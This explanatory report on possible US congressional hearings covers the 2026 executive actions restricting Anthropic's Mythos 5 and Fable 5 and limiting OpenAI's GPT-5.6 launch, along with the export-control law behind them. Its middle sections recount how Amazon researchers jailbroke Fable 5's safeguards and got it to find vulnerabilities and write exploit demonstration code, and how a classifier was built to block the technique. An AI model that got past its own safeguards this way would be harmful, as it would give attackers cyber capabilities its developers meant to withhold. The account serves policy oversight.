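# Congressional oversight hearings on executive control of frontier AI model releases

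## What is executive control of AI model releases, and why would Congress hold hearings on it?

In the United States, executive control of AI model releases means the use of presidential or agency power to decide or strongly influence when a company may offer a new AI model and who may use it. It became a political question in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic, which then cut off all its customers, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Two weeks later its competitor OpenAI limited the launch of a model at the government's request. In August the White House finished a standing procedure for reviewing such models but did not publish the text. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress,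 a left-leaning think tank, called on Congress to hold hearings on these actions.

### Models and releases

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models available at the time. General-purpose models can write, program and analyse, whereas older systems did one job. A model that counts as frontier today may not in a year, and only a few companies are near the frontier at any moment. The Center for American Progress puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese firms DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also building such models. According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, the government has its own category, the "covered frontier model", and agencies are to use a classified test of cyber capabilities to help determine which models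 belong in it.

The emphasis on cyber capabilities originated with Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company announced in April 2026 and withheld from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes Mythos as part of a new class of models that can find security flaws in software with great speed and precision. A defender can use such a model to repair a flaw and an attacker can use it to break in, so much depends on who gets the model first.

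A release decision covers when a model becomes available, to whom, and on what conditions, as well as any later withdrawal. Companies run most frontier models on computers they own or rent, and customers reach them over the internet, so a company can open access to a handful of organisations, widen it in stages, and close it again within a day. Organisations allowed to use a model before the general public, or instead of it, are called trusted partners. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards.

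### Timeline, April to December 2026

- April: Anthropic announces Mythos and gives a few partners access.
- 2 June: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, asking companies to share new models with the government for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.
- 12 June: Commerce bars non-US nationals from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5.
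- 26 June: The government lets Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected US companies and agencies, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).
- 26 June: OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners only, at the government's request.
- 30 June: Anthropic announces that the administration has lifted the export controls on both models.
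- 8 July: Axios reports that the administration has given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch of GPT-5.6.
- Mid-July: The White House launches Gold Eagle, a programme with the private sector to find and fix cyber vulnerabilities.
- 1 August: The White House meets its deadline for the review framework but will not disclose the contents, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported.
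- 29 September: Six companies sign a voluntary accord on safety controls and audits with Trump, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).
- 4 October: Trump announces a "Super Intelligence Force", an interagency task force on AI.
- 6 October: Two Democratic senators ask about industry influence on the framework, still unpublished, as Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, reported.
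- 15 October: The task force adopts its charter, which starts a 120-day clock for its work, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.
- 19 October: Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official on the task force, vows to use export controls on AI companies that do not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.
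- 10 November: Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduce a bill for mandatory pre-release reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
- 3 December: Officials and the accord's signatories set dates for the first controls and audits, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

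### Voluntary review or de facto licensing

The directive of 12 June was an order. The harder question is what to call the things the government has obtained by asking.

In July a White House official told the broadcaster CNBC that the administration gives no approvals for private AI releases and that any testing or meeting with its experts is "voluntary". The official said the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model, according to CNBC's report in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The June order supports this on paper, with a clause stating that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which organisations could have the newest models. One person added that future rollouts would need explicit government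 approval of each partner. These accounts are anonymous and partly about plans, so they deserve less weight than a document would.

Critics call the arrangement de facto licensing, meaning a review that is voluntary on paper but that companies cannot safely decline. The Center for American Progress grants that no single step amounts to a licensing regime but argues that the sequence does. Trump disclaimed licensing on 2 June. Ten days later Commerce imposed controls that took Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks after that OpenAI accepted a limited launch, and it launched broadly only after the reported green light. In this argument, the action against Anthropic showed other developers what might happen if they refused. A news report that Insurance Journal (2026) carried on 15 June, before OpenAI's launch, had similarly described the administration as moving to create the licensing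 regime that its order had disclaimed.

The argument is weakest on OpenAI's motive. The Center is certain that OpenAI took note of Anthropic's treatment, and it very likely did. But in its launch statement, the company mentioned a request and no threat. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news", which shows that he disliked the request, but people comply with requests they dislike for many reasons, including agreeing that the requester has a point.

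The administration also has an account of the June events that does not involve licensing. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities in Fable 5. If that is right, Commerce was responding to a specific danger and one company's handling of it, and developers that take warnings seriously have little to fear. Even the Center allows that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. The two accounts do not fully conflict, because officials can have a good reason to step in and still leave companies unable to refuse.

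Michael's October interview is probably the best public evidence for the critics, because he gave the warning as a government official and under his own name. According to SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것*, a Korean broadcaster's account of the interview, he cited the June controls on Anthropic as an example of the available tools. He also tied urgent action to the appearance of a real problem, which is closer to the administration's version. And he works at the Pentagon, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers these export controls, is part of the Commerce Department. The September accord is evidence against the critics, because it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, and Trump speaks of "self-policing".

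The clearest evidence that the system is voluntary would be a company that turned down a request to delay, released on its own date and suffered nothing. Without such a case, much depends on the wording of the request to OpenAI, and on whether anyone mentioned export controls while making it. OpenAI wrote that it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it gave notice or that it sought permission, whereas Quartz (2026) described the partners as government-vetted. Drafts of the partner list from before and after officials saw it would show which. The text of the August framework would show whether a developer may launch if the review period ends without a response or has to wait for an answer. Commerce's file on the 12 June directive should show whether officials acted on a technical finding about the models or on a complaint about Anthropic's attitude.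 Acting on such a complaint would be much harder to reconcile with a voluntary system.

Officials and companies hold nearly all of this evidence. More press reporting may reveal some of it, but Congress has better means of obtaining it.

### How a hearing works

In an oversight hearing, a House or Senate committee takes testimony on how the executive branch uses its powers. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold one, when, and on what subject. The majority also controls the witness list, though the rules of both chambers generally let the minority call its own witnesses on at least one day. The minority can't force a chair to hold a hearing. Republicans have led both chambers for the past two years. Democrats retake Congress in January 2027, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*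 (2026), which would give them the power to schedule hearings.

Witnesses usually submit a written statement, summarise it aloud, and then take questions from each member in turn, often for five minutes at a time. A practised official can fill five minutes without saying much, so committees tend to learn more from a witness when they already have the relevant documents. The chair may put witnesses under oath, which exposes them to prosecution for perjury if they lie. Knowingly false statements to a committee investigation can be a crime even without an oath. An open hearing leaves a public record that journalists, courts and later Congresses can compare with information that emerges later.

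Members of Congress can also seek answers without a hearing. Any member can write a letter, as the two senators did in October. A letter takes little effort and puts the questions on record, but the recipient can answer late, vaguely or not at all. Officials can also brief members or staff privately, usually without an oath or a public transcript. They may be franker there and can discuss classified material, but the members who attend often cannot repeat what they heard.

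Closed questioning can also be more formal than a briefing. Before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared at a public Senate hearing on 3 December, leaders of two House committees interviewed him in private for several hours as they examined whether advanced chips had reached China. Outsiders could read excerpts from his planned testimony but had no record of his answers, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Says US Government Never Warned Him*. That case concerned chips, but if an official answered questions about model releases in private, the public would likewise have no record of the answers.

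At a markup, by contrast, a committee goes through the text of a bill, votes on amendments and decides whether to send the bill on. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted a markup in September for the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill to which he hoped to add language on containing models. Members at a markup argue mostly with one another, and they can write a rule for future releases without finding out what happened in June.

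### What a hearing could be for

One purpose of hearings is to check a power that Congress delegated. BIS administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which gives officials wide discretion over what to control. The June action used these controls to block an AI model that customers were already using, which the research firm Gartner called a first for any government, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Few legislators probably had this in mind in 2018, and they have an obvious interest in learning how officials used the power. The request to OpenAI raises a slightly different concern. Officials may have used no statutory power there, in which case Congress would need to check whether they used a request to obtain something they had no authority to order.

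Hearings can also gather facts for a statute. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model before release, with a possible 30 more, and would generally make deployment depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. Hearings could help Congress judge whether 30 days is too long or too short. In the two June cases, the controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's restricted launch lasted 12 days up to the reported approval. The dates don't show how much of that time went to testing and how much to negotiation, but people who ran the tests could tell Congress.

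The drawbacks of delay need the same treatment. When Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, warned that the United States would lose the AI race if it bogged itself down in rules. Michael made a related complaint in November, quoted in Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, that "535 legislators" might write a regulation that kills the industry. If legislators take this complaint seriously, they have a reason to hear evidence before they draft regulation.

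The remaining purpose is to inform the public, which has little information so far. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that groups on the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the framework, and that few open-source developers were among those who got a preview. Until it is published, companies that want to build on frontier models or compete with them have no official text to plan around. The Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models has also stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

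A closed briefing cannot serve this last purpose. It serves fact-finding well, and may be the only suitable setting for discussing the classified cyber tests. It only partly checks delegated power, because members learn what officials did but the officials never have to defend it where voters, affected companies and the rest of Congress can hear them. Some testimony on model releases would have to be secret, but it is harder to see why secrecy should cover who made each decision, when, and under which law.

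## What would hearings need to establish about the Anthropic and OpenAI decisions?

Much of what the public knows about the June decisions comes from anonymous officials and company insiders. Firmer evidence includes two published statements from Anthropic, wording that reporters obtained from letters signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and David Sacks's on-the-record account of the administration's side. A hearing would have to check the anonymous accounts, which conflict on several points, against one another and against records from the time.

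### The dispute before the launch

Anthropic was on poor terms with the administration well before it released Fable 5. Earlier in the year the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on Pentagon work. The company had refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and challenged the label in court. Relations seemed to recover in April, when Anthropic consulted US security agencies about Mythos, as Herrera and Nolan recounted in *The week that changed AI* (2026). Under Project Glasswing, 12 technology and financial firms used Mythos to find and patch flaws in their own software, and about 40 US software companies later joined.

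The next expansion went badly. In a Washington Post report, which The Spokesman-Review also ran as *How Anthropic lost the White House’s trust*, unnamed White House officials said they had approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. The officials complained that Anthropic took days to name the additional organisations. An unnamed person close to Anthropic replied that the company had quickly cut off the Korean firm and had never withheld its name.

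One of these officials said that people at the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency were already pushing for export controls, while others in the administration urged caution. The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with controls at about this time (*They screwed us*, 2026), but the person close to Anthropic told the Post that the first threat came only on 12 June. If the officials are right, Amazon's later warning tipped a decision that was already close, and the jailbreak was only part of the reason. Drafts from Commerce would show whether anyone had prepared controls before Fable 5 came out.

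The two sides also disagree about whether the government had agreed to the launch. Anthropic says it received explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an unnamed source close to the company who makes a weaker claim, that Anthropic notified the government several times and nobody objected. Unnamed officials say that Anthropic failed to honour the executive order of 2 June. But the order gave agencies 60 days to design a review process, and Anthropic launched after seven days. The officials may have meant that the company should have waited. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* notes that Anthropic launched before the government had set up the clearinghouse the order called for. An email approving the launch, if one exists, would largely answer the officials' complaint.

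### From the launch to the shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

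Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government on Thursday 11 June. Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon said that he mentioned the problem on a call arranged to discuss something else, and that White House officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

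Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. An unnamed Anthropic source said that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a "national security threat" without giving details. Herrera and Nolan describe the demand as a choice between fixing the jailbreak and removing the models. Officials then held several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Bessent told him on one call that he was making a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited by Nolan (2026) in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

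Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence to export the two models or to give any foreign person access to them, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic says he gave no specifics about the danger, and the Harvard Law Review found that he cited a rule on military-intelligence uses without explaining which of those uses the models enabled. Unnamed officials told the Post that they had decided to ask President Trump to authorise the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

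Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes the 90 minutes as the time Anthropic had to comply with the letter. The Anthropic source places the deadline in the early afternoon, which would mean it passed almost three hours before the letter came. Phone logs could settle which account is correct. The timing matters because a company that declines a request by phone is in a different position from one that defies a legal order.

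The order's text left Americans in the United States free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched the models off for everyone by about 10 p.m. Officials may well have expected a full shutdown, since they say they had been asking for one all day. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, reads a Wall Street Journal report as official confirmation that a full shutdown was the aim. A committee could ask Lutnick whether he knew, when he signed the order, that Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality.

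### Eighteen days of negotiation

Senior Anthropic engineers arrived in Washington on Sunday 14 June. An unnamed official told the Post that the administration had asked for them on Friday morning and took the delay as a sign that the company saw no emergency. An Anthropic spokesperson said that technical staff had met officials remotely throughout the weekend. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. Britain asked for an exemption for its nationals and companies, and thezvi quotes press reports that the administration refused.

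An unnamed official told the Post that the controls would end once Anthropic had accounted for everyone who had received Mythos and had strengthened Fable 5's protections. Only the second condition concerned the jailbreak.

Mythos 5 came back first, although it had the weaker safeguards. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He listed the partners in an annex and lifted the licence requirement for them and for both their and Anthropic's foreign employees. The group included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). This order is easier to explain if officials cared more about who could use the model than about its safeguards.

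Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks dangerous requests. The company says the filter stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce centre that tests frontier models, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI's own record of these tests would be very useful to a committee. If its researchers did consider the old safeguards strong, Commerce should explain whether it acted before asking them or despite their findings.

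Anthropic made several promises on the same day. For models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government evaluators early access to the model and its safeguards, and assign technical staff to work with them. It will also share threat reports before publication and set aside computing power for government research. The company says these promises partly continue earlier work. Lutnick wrote only that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. Neither statement makes clear whether the promises were a condition of lifting the controls. Anthropic had filed papers for a stock market listing, as Bove notes, which gave it a strong reason to accept whatever terms it could get.

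### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The fullest signed account from the administration's side is second-hand. Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, posted it on 13 June. He wrote that he had talked with people inside and outside government and was setting out what he believed to be true, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, compared his account with Anthropic's and judged the facts murky. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported a further motive from one unnamed source, who said that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos.

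| Point in dispute | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | Sacks: it opened the way to operating a cyber weapon. | It was narrow, turned up minor vulnerabilities that people already knew of, and gave no access to Mythos-level abilities. |
| Did rival models pose the same danger? | Unnamed official: no, because none exceeded the level that Mythos had set. | Weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. |
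| Did the company refuse to act? | Sacks: Amodei would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model. Unnamed source: the company's first position was that this was "not a real issue". | Unnamed source close to the company: it did not refuse to resolve the issue. |
| Did suspected Chinese access play a part? | Unnamed source: yes, in part. | Spokesperson: the White House did not raise it when discussing the jailbreak. |
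| Was this connected to the Pentagon dispute? | Sacks and an unnamed White House official: no. | The company called the order a misunderstanding. |

Both sides accept that Amazon got past a safeguard, but they disagree about how much further someone could have gone. A demonstration covers only what the testers tried, and Anthropic itself calls the model behind Fable 5's safeguards the best at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials could reasonably worry that a method that unlocked one forbidden request would unlock worse ones. Anthropic answers that it had set the filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin.

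Anthropic found that three less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the one exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that Amazon's particular findings were unremarkable, but weaker evidence that the jailbreak could elicit nothing else. thezvi proposes a better test, which is to take software with a flaw that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not, then see whether someone using the jailbreak can get Fable 5 to exploit it. If CAISI or the National Security Agency ran anything similar before 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, a committee would probably learn more from the result than from any testimony about attitudes.

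The outside experts mostly side with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic gave her the report, so a committee should have someone else read it too. Officials have called her a "radical Democrat", but her politics have no bearing on whether her technical assessment is correct. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken with technical staff involved, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed his letter against the controls. That number deserves limited weight because the signatories had probably not read the report; Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had.

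Comparing Mythos with GPT-5.5 helps each side a little. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), an opinion article critical of the order, cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-5.5 completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. An earlier version of Mythos completed it more often. The administration can point to the gap between the models, and its critics can point out that GPT-5.5 also completed the attack.

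The timing of the alleged refusal helps explain how both sides could believe their own version. Anthropic did produce a fix, but it took up to 18 days. If it really had only 90 minutes, a demand to fix or withdraw the model was in practice a demand to withdraw it. Anthropic's statement that evening called a recall unjustified, which fits both Sacks's claim that Amodei declined and the claim that the company was willing to work on the problem while the model stayed up. Even thezvi, who thinks the government was wrong on the technical facts, thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked. Amodei and Bessent could both testify about their calls, but any notes taken at the time would be better evidence.

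The charge of retaliation rests on circumstantial evidence. According to Rozenshtein, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote after the order that "every passing day" showed the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. That comment does not show why Lutnick signed the letter, but messages between the Pentagon and Commerce from before he signed it might.

### Amazon as investor and informant

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplies much of its computing, and was a Glasswing launch partner. Few companies had more to lose from a shutdown, so simple sabotage is hard to believe. Amazon's unnamed sources told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed to Bessent his worry about the cyber capabilities of every lab's models. Herrera and Nolan report that nobody outside knows whether he expected export controls to follow, though he almost certainly knew how badly Anthropic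 and the administration got on.

Other unnamed sources describe something more deliberate. They told Axios that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report. According to Nolan, Politico quoted an unnamed source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. This is compatible with the public statement of an Amazon spokesperson, who said that governments often "seek our counsel" on security risks and that the company does not discuss the details. If officials did ask Amazon to test Fable 5, they may have been doing ordinary checks on a powerful product, or looking for grounds to act on a worry they already had. The date and wording of the request would help show which.

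A committee could also ask what Jassy told Bessent about Amazon's stake in Anthropic, and whether anyone at Amazon advised for or against controls. The other companies that called officials need the same scrutiny, especially any that sell competing models.

### OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6

According to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, one unnamed source told CNN that the White House asked OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 to limit the model to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI's own launch statement confirms that there was a request. The only evidence for the reason is the source's claim that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. The source also said that OpenAI agreed to the limits as a path towards a public launch.

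In a memo to staff that The Information obtained, Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that OpenAI had told officials this was not its preferred long-term model. His account is hard to reconcile with a White House official's statement in July that the administration gives no approvals for private releases. Messages between OpenAI and officials about individual customers would show whether officials ever rejected one and, if so, what OpenAI did.

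OpenAI opened the model to its partners on 26 June, the same day Lutnick let Mythos 5 return, and Axios reported clearance for a broad launch on 8 July. Government testers may have finished their work by then, OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards, or the administration may have lost interest in holding the model back.

The request offers some support for the administration's account of the Anthropic case. If GPT-5.6 matched Mythos and GPT-5.5 did not, officials may have been applying the same capability standard to both companies. They still treated the two differently. OpenAI negotiated a staged launch in advance, while Anthropic lost a product already on sale. Officials would presumably blame Anthropic for launching first, so hearings would need to establish whether someone in government had approved the launch of Fable 5.

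The request to OpenAI came from the White House, while the order to Anthropic came from Commerce, and Gold found AI companies confused about which agency was in charge. Hearings on June alone would miss any similar requests made later. OpenAI and Google should face the same questions about GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon: whether any official proposed a launch date, a limit on features or a list of customers, and what the company believed would happen if it refused. A staged launch doesn't by itself show that the government asked for one, since Anthropic chose on its own to keep Mythos from the public in April.

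### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed online, so most users had an alternative. Michael Semick, a Seattle entrepreneur who was building software with Fable 5, told the Post that losing it would slow his business down but not stop it. Nolan reported that, according to a British member of parliament, hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using the model. These anecdotes show what kind of harm was involved but don't establish how large it was.

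The loss to cyber defenders may have been more serious. Glasswing had identified over 10,000 high-severity or critical vulnerabilities before the shutdown, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, and the controls cut off even vetted American partners from Mythos 5 for two weeks. Glasswing members could tell a committee how many repairs they postponed. The controls may also do longer-term harm if foreign customers stop trusting American models. A Deutsche Bank strategist warned that anything more than a temporary restriction would be bad news for US technology firms, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), and politicians in France and Britain used the episode to argue for AI that Washington could not switch off.

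Members would also need to weigh all this against any harm the shutdown prevented. If a hostile group was already using the jailbreak, as officials reportedly suspected, 18 days offline may have been a small loss by comparison. Nolan noted that Semafor, Albergotti's publication, could not establish what evidence officials had for this suspicion. Members may have to hear that evidence in a closed session.

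### Open factual questions

| Question | What is known | Witness or document that could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided to restrict Anthropic's models? | Lutnick signed the letter. Unnamed officials say they resolved to ask Trump to authorise it. Kessler says there was no interagency review. | Lutnick, Bessent and Kessler; the decision memo; drafts from before 12 June |
| On what evidence did they act? | Officials had Amazon's warning. Anthropic says they gave it only verbal evidence of the flaw. One unnamed source adds suspected Chinese access. | Amazon's full report; any intelligence assessment, in closed session |
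| Did the government test comparable models first? | Anthropic ran its own comparison and says weaker models matched Amazon's findings. CAISI tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards, according to Anthropic. | CAISI's and the National Security Agency's testers; dated test results for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and others |
| Did Anthropic have approval to launch, and did it later refuse to act? | Anthropic claims explicit approval. Sacks says Amodei refused to fix or withdraw the model; an unnamed source close to the company denies a refusal. | Amodei and Bessent; emails about the launch; phone logs and notes from 12 June |
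| What was Amazon's part? | It is a major investor, found the jailbreak and told Anthropic. Unnamed sources disagree on whether the government sought its views. | Jassy and the researchers; messages between Amazon and officials; the names of the other companies that called |
| Who chose GPT-5.6's first customers, and why did the limits end? | OpenAI confirms a request. Altman wrote that the government approved customers one by one. Axios reported clearance on 8 July. | Altman and the White House staff who made the request; successive partner lists; test results up to 8 July |
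| What did the companies concede? | Anthropic added a stricter filter and promised early access, staff and computing power. OpenAI accepted a limited launch. | Company executives; any written terms; correspondence about the letters of 26 and 30 June |
| What did the shutdown cost users? | Both models were offline for everyone for two weeks, and Fable 5 for longer. Individual users and defenders describe delays. | Anthropic's usage records; Glasswing partners; hospitals and businesses that relied on Fable 5 |

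## What legal authority did the executive branch use, and what should a hearing ask about it?

Even if officials were right about every disputed fact in the Anthropic case, including how dangerous the jailbreak was, they still needed a law that allowed them to act. Commerce relied on export control law, which governs what leaves the country and what foreigners inside it receive. Nobody has settled whether a person who uses an AI model over the internet receives an export. The request to OpenAI raises a separate problem because officials may have made it without using any legal power.

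### The letter and its two legal grounds

BIS issues and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under ECRA. Exporters can usually check published lists of goods, software and technology to see whether they need a licence. BIS can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a named export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it published a broader rule. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic used the same tool but covered every foreign person in the world.

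Lutnick cited two provisions. One, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. It is one of the controls BIS introduced in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) to carry out an instruction in ECRA about foreign military intelligence services.

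The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines "end user" and "end use" narrowly. An end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section. An end use must involve work on military items, for example developing or operating something on the US Munitions List. BIS reviews licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so the letter was closer to a ban than the word "licence" suggests.

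Foreign military hackers would value a model that finds software flaws, and Mayer Brown accepts that public reporting gives BIS a factual basis for seeing a risk. But the firm finds no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or use. The rule would also have missed a Russian officer who posed as an American, because the letter allowed Americans to keep using the models. This weakens an argument Commerce could make for covering every country, which is that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and the officer could just as easily have evaded a narrower rule by posing as a Canadian.

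The other provision was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the part of ECRA that deals with emerging technology. The US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817* requires the Commerce Secretary to control such technology, including through interim controls, and gives "informing a person that a license is required" as an example. This wording helps the government in one respect, because it shows that Congress expected Commerce to use letters for this purpose.

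But the power applies only to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection requires the president to lead a continuing interagency process to identify technologies essential to national security. The process must include a notice and comment period, and must take into account how far other countries have developed the technology and whether controls would work. Kessler's claim that the order needed no interagency review may be correct for § 744.22, under which BIS can act alone. The claim is harder to reconcile with § 4817, unless the process had already identified models like Mythos 5, in which case Commerce should be able to say when.

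Section 4817 also contains a limit that commentators have mostly missed. The Harvard Law Review blog essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses a rule in sanctions law that protects "informational materials" from government controls, and treats it as a limit that the export regulations lack. But § 4817(b)(4) bars Commerce from using § 4817 to control technology described in the part of sanctions law that contains the rule, so the limit arguably applies because Lutnick relied on § 4817. It is far from obvious that an AI model or its answers are informational materials, since Congress wrote the rule with things like books and films in mind. The rule also has exceptions.

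Under a further clause, Commerce need not require a licence when a company sells a finished item that it generally offers to customers. This doesn't help Anthropic much, because Commerce may still require one.

### A prompt from Ohio

A Canadian engineer on a work visa in Columbus, Ohio, might ask Fable 5 to check a program for security flaws and receive an answer from a server in Virginia. Would Anthropic have exported anything to her?

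Her immigration status matters because permanent residents, citizens and certain "protected individuals" are exempt from this part of the rules, according to *Deemed Exports* by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). If she had a green card, the question would not arise. An "is informed" letter can require a licence only for an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country, and BIS cannot use one to turn some other activity into an export.

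Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an export is normally a shipment or transmission out of the United States. Nothing here left the country, so Commerce would have to rely on the deemed export rule, which covers the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats such a release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, here Canada. A "release" happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone passes either to that person in speech or writing.

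#### The weights

The engineer never saw the model's weights (its trained parameters), which stayed on the server. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export control law because they are the technology itself. But he points out that a control on them would not apply to ordinary users of a model that runs on its developer's servers. It would affect Anthropic's own foreign employees, perhaps including researchers who could fix the jailbreak.

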